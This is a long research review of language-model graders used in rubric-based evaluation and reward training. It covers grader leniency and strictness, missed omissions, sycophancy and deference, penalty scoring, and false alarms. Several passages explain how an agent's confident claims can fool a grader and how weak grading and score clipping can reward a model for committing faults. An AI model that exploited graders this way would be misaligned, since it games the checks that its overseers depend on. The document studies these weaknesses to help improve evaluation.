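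Sun and colleagues conclude that a confident closing claim can fool a grader. That is plausible, but their tests support it only indirectly, because they didn't vary the agent's closing claim alone. Removing the reasoning reduced accuracy much less than removing both the reasoning and the actions, so the actions may matter more than the reasoning. The screenshot tests also kept at least one image, so they don't show how graders would do without any.

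Whether these acceptances are leniency depends on the grader. On the hard runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 distinguished success from failure about equally well (J of 0.36 and 0.40), so Sonnet's many extra acceptances are mostly leniency. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly everything on the same runs, but its J was almost zero, so making it stricter would not have helped it find the failures.

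### Why missing content is hard to find

Unlike an agent's false claim, an omission leaves nothing to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied omissions in AI-written notes of medical consultations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions accounted for 54% to 86% of all errors. A grader checks a note by reading it alongside the transcript and flagging problems.

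The researchers needed notes with a known gap. They had models list the facts in each transcript, then used the lists to repair clinicians' reference notes before treating them as the standard, because all 98 notes they examined differed materially from the corresponding transcripts. They then made 500 flawed copies, each paired with its repaired original. In 298 they deleted the main statement of a fact, and in 202 they added or altered something.

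Eight versions of a grader, all built on the same GPT model, judged the notes. The versions covered every combination of three choices:

- whether to check only that the transcript supported the note, or also that nothing important was missing
- whether to answer yes or no, or give a score from 0 to 10
- whether to ask once, or combine eight answers

Fox and colleagues measured how often the flawed note scored below its original, counting a tie as half. They call this paired discrimination. Chance is 0.5, so the scale matches that of balanced accuracy rather than J. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The low end of the omission range is unsurprising because four versions had no instruction to look for omissions, but the four that did scored only 0.54 to 0.63. When the missing fact was clinically critical, the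 best version scored only 0.68.

A Gemini model had a similar gap, scoring 0.95 to 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. People may not have this gap. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, only a quarter to a third of each.

The gap probably arises because an omission leaves no passage in the note for the grader to compare with the transcript. If the transcript mentions an allergy to clindamycin and the note lists penicillin instead, the grader can compare the two passages. If the note leaves out the allergy, every sentence in it may still agree with the transcript. To notice the omission, a grader asked "Is anything missing?" has to start from the transcript, recognise without being told that the note should include the allergy, and search the note for it.

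*AbsenceBench*, a 2025 benchmark that Fox and colleagues discuss, found the same weakness when models compared an original text with an edited copy. The models found insertions far more easily than deletions. The paper's explanation is that language models give weight, or "attention", to pieces of their input, and deleted text isn't there to receive any. Marking each gap with a placeholder made deletions much easier to detect. A grader's developer can't use this fix because they would need to know where the gaps are.

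### Asking differently and changing the task

If this explanation is right, rephrasing the open question shouldn't help much. Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of change:

- **What to check:** Asking a yes/no grader to look for missing information raised the share of omissions it flagged from 9.6% to 40.3%. But the share of complete notes it flagged also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%.
- **Answer format:** Using a score instead of yes or no lowered both shares.
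- **Repetition:** Combining eight answers improved the ordering of pairs slightly but didn't make the flags on single notes useful.
- **Wording:** Adding an instruction to report omissions to a different grader's prompt raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms steady at 12.1%.
- **Automatic optimisation:** A program that rewrites prompts improved the best version's paired score by only 0.004 on new data.

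The researchers say all five moved the grader's threshold without producing usable detection. The wording change did slightly more than move the threshold, since it caught more omissions without raising the false alarm rate, but that rate was 12.1%, above the 10% they consider practical.

The graders in these tests also had no reasoning budget before they answered. With a large budget, one version's paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, so graders that reason at length may do better than the headline range suggests. Scores on added or altered content rose too, so the gap between the two kinds of error didn't close.

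Two methods that changed the task worked better. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second step removes weak entries and rates the rest by importance. The grader then checks the note for each fact and flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method lists and checks the facts in a single call, using a prompt that the optimisation program wrote, and flags any note that scores below 10. This prompt was useful only when the model was allowed to reason.

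Treating "the note is complete" as the criterion, and a flag as a verdict of "not met", allows a comparison using J and the generosity measure P₊, both worked out here from the published rates:

| Grader | Omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged | J | P₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| Support and completeness, yes/no | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
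| Support and completeness, average of eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Listing and checking in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.31 | 0.91 |

Asking about completeness made the yes/no grader much less lenient but barely better at finding omissions. The single-call method has the same P₊ as the grader in the first row but a far higher J. The original grader's main problem was therefore poor discrimination, although missing 90% of omissions makes it look extremely lenient.

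The list accounted for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, a grader that received the list but still gave the whole note one score improved from 0.57 to 0.63, while separate verdicts on a similar list of facts reached 0.79. Even when a grader has the list, its overall score can fail to reflect a single missing fact.

Averaging the separate verdicts hides the omission again, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. The average was 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

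Even the better method missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Separate verdicts cost $0.45 per note, ten times as much as the single call. They are also poor at catching invented content, because inventions don't remove any listed fact. On 261 notes from commercial products, false alarms rose to 22.4% for separate verdicts and 44.2% for the single call. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because reviewers hadn't established that the notes were complete, but the original thresholds didn't work for these notes.

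The test may also favour these methods because the researchers built it, too, by listing facts from transcripts. They note that a simpler procedure with different prompts did about as well as separate verdicts, but it also lists facts from the transcript, so it doesn't remove the concern. On ten notes where the fact-checking method and the best ordinary grader disagreed, a physician who didn't know which verdict came from which method agreed with the fact-checking method every time. This is better evidence, though the physician was one of the study's authors.

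Of the 57 notes that repeated the deleted fact elsewhere, separate verdicts flagged none and the single call flagged four. The repeated fact was usually under a different heading, where a hurried reader might miss it. Accepting these notes is an error only if the criterion specifies where the fact belongs. A criterion such as "the note records the allergy" would still be met.

Most rubric criteria already specify what to look for, so they resemble the separate checks more than the open question. A grader checking "Lists signs of stomach bleeding" can search for those signs, whereas one checking "covers all the important risks" has to work out what might be missing. Graders should therefore overlook omissions most often when the criteria are broad. With specific criteria, a likelier problem is that the grader finds something close, such as a vague warning about the stomach, and accepts it.

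### Adding requirements

Graders also add requirements that a criterion doesn't state. Peng and colleagues call this *requirement expansion* and list it with partial satisfaction as the two main failures of leading models. In one case, an answer described GitHub filters for code that matches public code. The human label was "met", but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the answer because it didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard. GPT-5.4 was strict in the same way in coding sessions, and it also applied rules whose conditions had never arisen. For instance, a rule to report failing tests doesn't apply to a run in which every test passes.

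The graders in OSReward made the same kind of error when they rejected successful runs because the agent had taken an unexpected route or a detour. Under the prompt, neither was a reason to fail a run that reached the right result.

Adding a requirement to a criterion can make a grader stricter, or only less accurate. Suppose the criterion is "explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining". A grader that also demands the biological mechanism has set a higher standard for the same quality, so it will reject thin explanations before full ones. A grader that insists on the word "lining" looks strict but discriminates poorly, because it may reject a good explanation and accept a poor one that contains the word.

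A grader that also accepts partial answers can still have the right met-rate, because the two errors offset each other, but both lower its J. Whether accepting or rejecting an answer is the error depends on who supplies the labels. Peng and colleagues instructed annotators to accept clear paraphrases, so demanding an explicit statement that the filter was necessary counted as an error. Under the taxonomy in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, accepting the same answer might count as treating implied content as stated. One of that study's three reference models was Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model that rejected the GitHub answer. Requiring all three to agree limits the influence of a single strict model, but it can't correct for strictness that all three share.

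## Whether training models to be agreeable makes them lenient graders

One explanation for lenient grading is that developers train chat models to be agreeable, which also makes them more generous graders. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in two stages. *Instruction tuning* trains it on example requests paired with good replies. *Preference training* then rewards the kinds of replies that people prefer, or that a model trained on people's choices predicts they would prefer.

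The argument has three steps:

1. Both stages reward polite, affirming replies.
2. The model therefore starts with a higher expectation that the right verdict is favourable.
3. It then needs stronger evidence to reject a response than to accept one.

The third step follows from the second by arithmetic. Let π be the probability that the grader gives to "met" before reading the response. Let L be how many times likelier the response's content is if the criterion is met than if it isn't. A grader that picks the likelier verdict accepts when

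$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times L > 1$$

Suppose a vague warning about the stomach halves the odds that the response meets the criterion about signs of bleeding (L = 0.5). A grader with π = 0.5 starts with odds of 1, ends with 0.5, and rejects the response. A grader with π = 0.8 starts with odds of 4, ends with 2, and accepts it. The second grader rejects a response only when the evidence against it is stronger than four to one.

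If the argument is right, a tuned model should have a higher TPR and a lower TNR than its base version on the same items, with most of the change in close cases. A starting expectation of 0.8 is right if 80% of criteria really are met, but it becomes a problem when the grader moves to worse work. Verdicts alone can't show whether a grader expects good work or training has made it reluctant to deliver bad news, since either could produce this pattern.

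### Sycophancy and deference

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to, so it requires a person whose views or wishes the model can detect. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tests for it by stating a wrong answer before each question, as in "I believe the right answer is B." A rubric grader usually sees no such statement, because its prompt is a template in which nobody has a visible stake in the verdict. Deference, such as taking an agent's word that it saved a file, requires only a claim in the graded text.

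| Tendency | What triggers it | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| General leniency from training | Being asked to grade | Compare the base and tuned versions of one grader |
| Sycophancy | A person's known view or stake | Add "I wrote this answer and I'm happy with it" to the prompt |
| Deference | A claim in the graded text | Add "This covers every warning sign" to the response |

Early research on sycophancy made the training explanation popular. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, recount two of its main findings. Perez and colleagues showed that dialogue models echo users' stated views. Sharma and colleagues then found that both people and the models trained to predict their preferences often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply. These findings support the claim that training makes models agreeable, but learning to agree with a user is different from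 learning to grade a third party's work generously.

### Base and tuned versions of one model

A direct test would give the same responses and criteria to a base model and its tuned version, then report both error rates for each. No published study appears to make this comparison for rubric graders. In a related test, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures how often models accept wrong solutions to problems, treating base and post-trained models as separate families. But its averages for different families cover different sets of solutions. For example, the cross-family average for a base Llama model includes solutions by tuned Llama models but not base ones, while the average for a tuned Llama model does the reverse.

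Yang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on one-word verdicts. They studied three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against all 2,000 posters. The table shows how often each model cleared them:

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
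|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2% | 81.7% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 99.7% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80.0% | 95.2% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

All three finished models were very lenient towards the poster, but they didn't all become more lenient during training. The base models gave nearly the same label whatever the post said, which makes them a poor baseline for judging the effect of training. SmolLM3's base model happened to give the unfavourable label and OLMo's the favourable one, so tuning made SmolLM3 more lenient and OLMo less lenient.

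A second test used 1,591 pairs of posts. In each pair, one post told the story from the side the forum had cleared, and the other retold it from the opposing side. The final Tülu model cleared both parties in 99.7% of the pairs, so it gave different verdicts in at most 0.3% of them, and its J here can't exceed 0.003. The limit for the final OLMo model is 0.125. These models were lenient and had little ability to tell the two sides apart.

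The posts are written in the first person, which makes the result hard to apply to rubric grading. A model that finds the poster not at fault may be siding with the person who seems to be asking, rather than being lenient in general. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) helps separate these explanations. The model first judges a post as the work of an unspecified other person, then receives the same text as a message from the user. Leniency in the first stage can't be sycophancy towards the poster. A shift between the stages is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because the second stage also drops the instruction to evaluate.

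### What each training stage changes

Other tests by Yang and colleagues show that tuning makes models more affirming only in some ways. When people asked for advice, the base models validated their feelings in 37% to 47% of coherent replies, and the instruction-tuned models did so in 65% to 84%. For replies written by people, the figure was 19%. The models also became more likely to share a user's stated opinion. The base models did so in about 72% of cases and the final models in 92% to 94%. A neutral model would do so in 50%.

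However, the base models already accepted the premise of a loaded statement in 77% to 86% of coherent replies, compared with 84% to 89% for the final models. Most of this tendency came from training on ordinary text. Accepting a user's premise is arguably closer to marking an unmet criterion as met than emotional validation is.

The models gave way to pushback on facts less often after instruction tuning. When the researchers challenged correct answers to maths and medical questions, the base models switched to a wrong answer in 59% to 78% of exchanges, compared with 51% to 61% for the instruction-tuned models. SmolLM3's rate fell to 24.5% at an intermediate stage, then rose to 53.4% after instruction tuning.

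Preference training, which usually gets most of the blame, had a smaller role. It raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. It may still have had an indirect effect, because stronger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the instruction-tuning data. Yang and colleagues can't trace that influence, and they caution that their results may not hold for larger models.

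An older comparison is evidence against the training explanation, at least for acquiescence. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) put survey questions to base and chat versions of Llama 2 in three sizes. For 176 questions, they replaced a neutral choice, such as whether the United States had become more united or more divided, with an invitation to agree, such as "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?" Such changes in wording were more likely to shift the base models' answers than the chat models'. But typing errors disturbed the chat models more easily, so they weren't steadier in general. The study can't show leniency, because survey questions about opinions have no right answer.

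Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Instructed to Bias* that three other biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models. One was belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. This bias could lead a grader to accept a plausible answer that is missing a step. That leniency would come from the answer's plausibility rather than from the agreeableness proposed in the hypothesis.

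### Graders that know someone's opinion

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that includes a sycophancy test for graders that choose the better of two responses. The researchers started with pairs that people had ranked. A language model rewrote the worse response to agree with or flatter the user, and removed any agreement or flattery from the better one. A stronger model then checked that the better response was still better, which left 295 pairs. The score is the share of a grader's originally correct choices that became wrong after the rewriting.

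| Grader | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2% |
| o4-mini | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% |
| Auto-J-13B, trained for grading | 50.3% |

This test measures whether a grader rewards flattery aimed at somebody else. It can't measure whether the grader accepts too much, because the grader has to pick a winner each time. Some of the changes in its judgments may be noise. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is much clearer evidence of a bias.

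The benchmark also allows a partial comparison of training stages, because it includes three reward models built from base, instruction-tuned and further trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Reward models return a score instead of a written verdict. Flattery overturned 18.8%, 19.8% and 20.5% of their correct choices, respectively. Each model made about 240 to 250 correct choices, so each figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the small rise could easily be chance. All three versions were also given extra training to score responses, which may have hidden earlier differences between them.

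Stated opinions can change a grader's choice. In another JudgeBiasBench test, the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse response. Among the eleven graders that write out their judgments, this claim reversed between 8.8% and 43.6% of correct choices. *Check My Work?* (2025) found a similar effect when models answered questions in a simulated lesson, where mentioning an answer made a model more likely to choose it. The effect was weaker in more capable models and when the model was already nearly certain.

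But graders don't always give higher scores when told that others approve. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven models score answers from 1 to 10, then added cues without changing the answers' content. With Llama 3.1 8B, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by an average of 1.56 points, but a note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46. The model did defer to a claim that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined", which raised the score by about 0.78.

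All seven graders reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while favourable cues raised them by only 0.02 to 0.24, even excluding the two kinds of favourable cue that lowered scores. A grader that needed strong evidence to mark an answer down should not deduct points so readily over an irrelevant remark. The scores had room to rise, since the standard prompt asked for strict grading and the averages were between 5 and 6. However, the graders gave scores rather than yes/no verdicts, so the same cues might not move many answers across a pass mark.

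### Bias directions inside a grader

Xu and colleagues also looked for the source of these shifts in three of the models. They recorded each model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it computes its output, with and without a cue, and used the typical difference as the cue's direction in the space of activations. Adding this direction while the model read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score. Subtracting it while the model read an altered answer returned the score to near normal. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

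The directions differ between kinds of cue. When the direction for one cue was used to imitate another, it produced a smaller shift than the correct direction, which had two to two and a half times the effect, but a much larger shift than random directions. This suggests that the cues share some internal mechanism, but that no single mechanism controls how generously a model grades. The steering tests covered three cues that lower scores, so they explain unfair penalties better than undeserved passes. They also didn't compare base and tuned models, so they can't show whether training created the directions.

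Yang and colleagues found a direction for sycophancy in each of their three models. Steering strongly along it made the models answer "Agree" even when siding with the user meant disagreeing. This might mean that siding with a person and affirming a statement overlap inside a model, which would support the hypothesis, but the models may simply have favored option A, which was "Agree" in these questions. The researchers found that a preference for letters dominated the test at the layers where steering had the most effect.

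### How much of the argument holds

There is good evidence that training makes models agreeable, though instruction tuning seems to matter more than preference training. There is much less evidence that this agreeableness makes them lenient graders. Finished models often side with the person asking, but rubric grading prompts seldom identify that person. Huang found that some newer models prefer affirmative verdicts. That preference doesn't require an identified asker, but it isn't leniency, because it applies to both a question and its reverse.

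The error rates of lenient graders don't show whether training them to be agreeable made them lenient. Jain and colleagues call the pattern of errors "agreeableness", but a grader that failed to notice faults would produce the same pattern, however its developers had trained it.

Strict graders are a problem for any claim that agreeable training settles the matter. gpt-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were both harsher than physicians on HealthBench criteria, and most of the models that Braun saw move towards "no" were instruction-tuned. Models from one family can also lean in opposite directions. In Hasan and colleagues' logic questions, where +1 means always answering "yes" and −1 always "no", the six Qwen 3 models scored as follows:

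| Size (billions of parameters) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | +0.84 | +0.53 | −0.57 | +0.28 | −0.39 | −0.17 |

Despite these cases, the evidence supports agreeable training as a possible contributor to leniency, most plausibly when the person being judged is also the person asking. A strict model might have been even stricter without its training in politeness, or later training might have cancelled the effect. But the evidence doesn't show that such training is the general cause of low true negative rates, and a developer can't tell how lenient a grader is from how warmly it chats.

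The open models that Yang and colleagues used would make a direct test fairly easy. Each saved copy could grade the same physician-labelled criteria, with no author or opinion in the prompt. The base versions would need a few worked examples to give usable verdicts, and the mix of "met" and "not met" in those examples could skew the verdicts. The test would have to give every version the same examples and vary that mix across runs, or it might measure the effect of the examples instead of the model's leniency.

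## What leniency does to penalty criteria

Most of the evidence on lenient graders comes from positive criteria, which they mark "met" too often. On penalty criteria, "met" means the response contains the fault, so a lenient grader gives that verdict too rarely.

For a penalty of $w$ points, the average deduction is $w \times \text{TPR}$ for a response that commits the fault and $w(1-\text{TNR})$ for one that doesn't. Leniency reduces the first deduction, and acquiescence increases the second. These two invented graders behave identically on positive criteria:

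| | Lenient grader | Acquiescent grader |
|---|---|---|
| Positive criteria, TPR / TNR | 95% / 65% | 95% / 65% |
| Penalty criteria, TPR / TNR | 65% / 95% | 95% / 65% |
| Average deduction from a clean response (8-point penalty) | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Average deduction from a faulty response | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Both graders deduct only 4.8 points more from a faulty response than from a clean one, when the difference should be 8. The acquiescent grader also deducts an extra 2.4 points from every response.

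A low TPR on penalties doesn't prove that a grader is lenient, because a grader that skims a long response will also miss faults. On positive criteria, the same skimming would lower the response's score. Some penalties also describe an omission, such as "fails to mention the risk of bleeding", and graders are poor at noticing what is missing.

### When committing a fault raises the score

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric also gave 5 points for naming a specific painkiller the user could take instead. Under correct grading, a response that names naproxen would earn those 5 points but lose 8 for recommending another drug of the same class, leaving it 3 points below a response that names no painkiller.

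Now suppose the grader's discrimination (J) is 0.8 on the positive criterion and 0.4 on the penalty. Multiplying each weight by J gives its effective weight, so naming naproxen changes the expected score by

$$5 \times 0.8 - 8 \times 0.4 = 4 - 3.2 = +0.8$$

Committing the fault now raises a response's expected score, so a model trained on these scores could learn to commit it. An overly strict grader can have the same effect as a lenient one. J is 0.4 whether the grader catches 45% of faults and clears 95% of clean responses, or catches 95% and clears 45%. In the second case the grader penalizes most clean responses too, so avoiding the fault reduces the expected penalty only a little.

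The fault no longer raises the expected score once J on the penalty reaches 0.5. A rubric writer could instead raise the penalty, but at a J of 0.4 even 10 points, the largest penalty on HealthBench's scale, would only cancel the gain. Restoring the correct 3-point loss would take a penalty of 17.5 points, which would also more than double the points deducted each time the grader wrongly applies the penalty.

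How likely this is depends on the fault. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three graders scored medical answers and copies with an inserted error. All three were best at separating the two when the error was a missed contraindication, a wrong treatment or a misjudged level of urgency. Most of them did worst on wrong thresholds, wrong doses, overconfidence, overgeneralisation and failure to ask for information. The naproxen error is probably one of the easier ones to catch, so a response that named a suitable drug at the wrong dose would be more likely to benefit from its error.

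### Subtracting for faults or crediting their absence

Two scoring rules for penalties are in common use. Let $S$ be a response's net points, $P$ the total positive weight, and $N$ the total penalty weight without its minus sign. The HealthBench rule gives $S/P$. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, also define a version that credits each fault avoided:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{S+N}{P+N}$$

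For any one prompt, this adds the same $N$ points to every response before dividing. Both rules therefore rank the responses in the same order, and a fault that raises a response's score under one rule also raises it under the other.

The rules give different results when a benchmark averages over prompts. If a rubric has 10 positive points and 30 penalty points, the second rule gives an empty response 0.75. A prompt with many penalty points also has less influence on differences between models, because the same net points are divided by 40 instead of 10.

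Akyürek and colleagues use the second rule to compare categories of criteria, because some prompts have only penalties in a given category, and the HealthBench rule would then divide by zero. For rubrics that contain only penalties, Rao and Callison-Burch similarly start the score at 1 and lower it with each fault.

In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents that build financial spreadsheets, every criterion scores 1 if the grader or a fixed rule finds no mistake, and 0 otherwise. A grader that overlooks a mistake therefore awards full credit for that criterion.

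Clipping scores at zero has a larger effect on incentives. Take two responses that earn nothing else, one naming naproxen and the other naming no painkiller. The grader has a TPR and TNR of 0.9 on the positive criterion, and a TPR of 0.45 and TNR of 0.95 on the penalty. If its errors are independent, the average points are:

| Scoring | Names naproxen | Names nothing | Effect of naming naproxen |
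|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unclipped | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Correct, clipped at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded, unclipped | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Graded, clipped at zero | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2.0 |

With scores clipped at zero, even a perfect grader does not discourage the fault in a weak response. An imperfect grader rewards the fault more than twice as much as it would without clipping, because clipping removes the negative scores that would have offset the gains from missed faults. Clipping has no effect on a response with at least 8 other points, since the penalty can't push its score below zero.

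Akyürek and colleagues clip only a model's average score, which avoids most of this problem because negative scores on single prompts still count. *LexRubric* doesn't clip scores, and the weakest legal model tested averaged just below zero on the hard consultation questions. Ren reports credit and penalties separately, which shows whether a low score comes from missing content or from faults.

### Verdicts with the wrong sign

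Penalty criteria also make a grader more likely to report the opposite of its own correct judgment, usually because it treats "true" as "good". This mistake is neither lenient nor strict.

The HealthBench-style prompts include examples meant to prevent this. Li and colleagues use one that pairs the criterion "Is overly verbose" with a concise response, so the right verdict is "false".

Other projects tell the grader whether a criterion is positive or negative. The instructions in *LexRubric* state whether the item is negative, and Rao and Callison-Burch label each criterion as positive or negative and define "met" as "present". These labels should reduce confusion about the sign, but they also show the grader which verdict would lower the response's score. A lenient grader might then avoid that verdict, and neither project measures whether this happens.

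*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a clear case of an inverted verdict. While checking graders before an experiment, Han and Kim used a HealthBench criterion that a response passes only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. They invented an exchange in which the user had already supplied everything needed and the response consisted only of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the response asked follow-up questions and should fail, but then returned "true", adding "(meaning it fails the rubric requirement)".

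For this criterion, "true" should have meant the fault was absent. Haiku seems to have used it to mean the fault was present, which would have been right for a penalty criterion. GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, gave the same wrong verdict but no explanation, so its error may have had a different cause. One invented exchange can't show how often graders make this mistake.

If a grader reverses a random share $q$ of its verdicts, its discrimination J falls to $(1-2q)J$, so reversing one verdict in ten reduces J by a fifth. Haiku's explanation was correct in this case, so a program that compares explanations with verdicts could have caught the error.

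Sometimes a criterion's sign doesn't match its wording. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a version of HealthBench that clinicians adapted for Japan, found a criterion worth +10 for a response that "incorrectly states" that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines. The statement is correct, according to the criterion's own justification. One reviewer wanted to replace the points with a large penalty, but the final version kept the 10 points and changed "incorrectly" to "correctly". Under the original wording, a careful grader would have withheld the points from good responses.

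The reviewers also deleted penalties that merely negated an existing positive criterion. Such pairs count one failing twice. For example, a response that doesn't recommend seeing a doctor earns no points on the positive criterion and also loses points on the penalty. These pairs could still be useful for testing a grader, because marking both criteria as met is a contradiction.

Projects can also interpret the same criteria in opposite ways. The RaR-Science dataset gives negative weights to criteria about pitfalls. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead takes "yes" to mean that the response avoids the pitfall, and removes the minus signs. This works only if the grader also answers "yes" when the response avoids the pitfall. If it answers "yes" when the pitfall is present, the response earns points for containing it.

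### Empty answers and deliberately large penalties

Before anyone labels a response, a developer can catch some wrongly applied penalties by giving the grader an empty answer with each criterion. Every verdict should be "not met", except on penalties for leaving something out, because an empty answer contains neither the wanted content nor any other fault.

In *EvidenceAgentBench*, Gumus (2026) ran this test on a benchmark of 65 clinical questions that agents answer by searching the medical literature. In the first run, the grader reported a refusal for 14 of 30 empty answers because it treated the lack of an answer as a refusal. Gumus reworded the penalty to require an explicit refusal in the text, and all 745 criteria then passed.

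Even after passing the test, the grader wrongly applied the refusal penalty to nine runs in which the agent had run out of messages before answering, because it treated the last unfinished line as a deflection. The test is also too easy to reveal much leniency on positive criteria, since a grader that accepts vague warnings may still reject a blank page.

The benchmark's penalties are large on purpose. An answer loses 6 points for citing a source that the agent never retrieved, more than the 5 points it earns for getting both the direction and the size of the effect right. Each rubric has only 10 to 12 positive points, so an answer with this fault can't score above 0.5, and Gumus counts anything below 0.6 as a failure.

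A penalty this large needs a reliable detector. In a pilot, the grader missed fabricated citations and reported fabrications that weren't there, so Gumus replaced it with a program that compares the cited identifiers with those the agent retrieved. The program penalized ten answers, nine of which would otherwise have passed. In eight of the ten, the agent had mistyped the identifier of a source it had retrieved. Even with a perfect detector, whoever writes the rubric must decide whether a typing slip deserves the same penalty as an invented source.

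A language model still judged the 4-point penalty for citing an irrelevant source as support. On 169 answers, Gemma 4 31B applied the penalty to 1%, a model called Ripple to 5%, and Laguna S 2.1 to 43%. Many of the cited sources were indirect and were often described that way in the answers, so it was debatable whether the penalty should apply.

Laguna's grades also show why a high met-rate needn't mean leniency. When Laguna and Gemma disagreed on these answers, Laguna marked the criterion "met" 131 times and Gemma 49 times, yet Laguna still gave every agent a lower average score than Gemma did. The irrelevant-source penalty accounts for about 71 of the 131 cases, and without it the split would be roughly 60 to 49. Laguna's scores also changed which agents Gumus could rank above others. Physicians haven't yet graded these answers, so it isn't clear which model applied the penalty correctly.

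### Fault detectors that fire too often

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault-finding system that raised many false alarms. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses 21 graders to check its products' output, each for a single fault such as flattery, factual error or bias. Over six months, the graders reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks, and a second model did not confirm 94% of those failures. If graders were generous by nature, we would expect such a system to miss many faults and raise few false alarms.

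The second model might have been too lenient, but the team's check of flags on a synthetic benchmark supports the same conclusion. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The 21 graders had each judged 2,482 cases, about 52,000 checks in total, so they wrongly flagged roughly 7.6% of clean cases. That is a TNR of about 92%, which would look respectable in most tests of graders, but nearly all the flags were wrong because real faults were so rare.

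Rohlfs and colleagues chose a suitable model for each grader, required up to five repeated runs to agree before flagging a response, and narrowed what counted as a failure. Some of the new rubrics excluded judgment calls, some required a fault to dominate the response, and some replaced a checklist with a verdict on the whole response. The checklists had given graders many separate reasons to fail a response. If each of ten items has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of clean responses will trigger at least one.

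The number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and 43 of them were correct. The new set-up found more real faults and raised far fewer false alarms. To check that it hadn't become too lenient, the team tested it on 570 invented responses with obvious violations. All 21 graders caught every violation in their own set, whereas some had previously missed up to a quarter.

The study doesn't separate the effects of the three changes, and we can't infer from obvious violations what happens to subtle ones. Requiring a fault to dominate the response would be a poor rule for the ibuprofen penalty, since one sentence recommending naproxen can do harm even if the rest of the answer is good. The team didn't apply that rule to its most critical graders, such as those for student safety and factual accuracy.

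These graders returned "pass" or "fail", so a preference for the word "yes" can't explain the false alarms. They were strict, applying broad definitions of failure too readily. So graders can flag too many faults as well as too few, and when faults are rare, a small error rate on clean responses can matter more than missed faults.

In a rubric, such errors lower the scores of good responses. If the grader has a TNR of 92% and the rubric has four 8-point penalties, a response with none of these faults loses an average of 2.6 points. Models that produce few faults lose the most points this way, because the grader has more chances to penalize them wrongly.

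### Error rates for positive and penalty criteria

No published study appears to compare a grader's error rates on positive criteria and penalties in HealthBench or PRBench. Ren separates met criteria from unmet ones, but not positive criteria from penalties. Akyürek and colleagues had three models and pairs of experts grade responses to 101 legal and financial tasks, and measured agreement as the average of the F1 scores for met and unmet criteria. The models scored between 0.77 and 0.80 against the experts, and the experts scored 0.81 against each other, but these figures also combine positive criteria and penalties.

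Pooling positive and penalty criteria can hide leniency completely. If the lenient grader from the opening table judged equal numbers of each kind, and half of each were met, its pooled TPR and TNR would both be 80%. It would look unbiased even though it errs in the response's favour on both kinds. The acquiescent grader's pooled rates would be 95% and 65%, which would show that it is biased but make the bias look like leniency.

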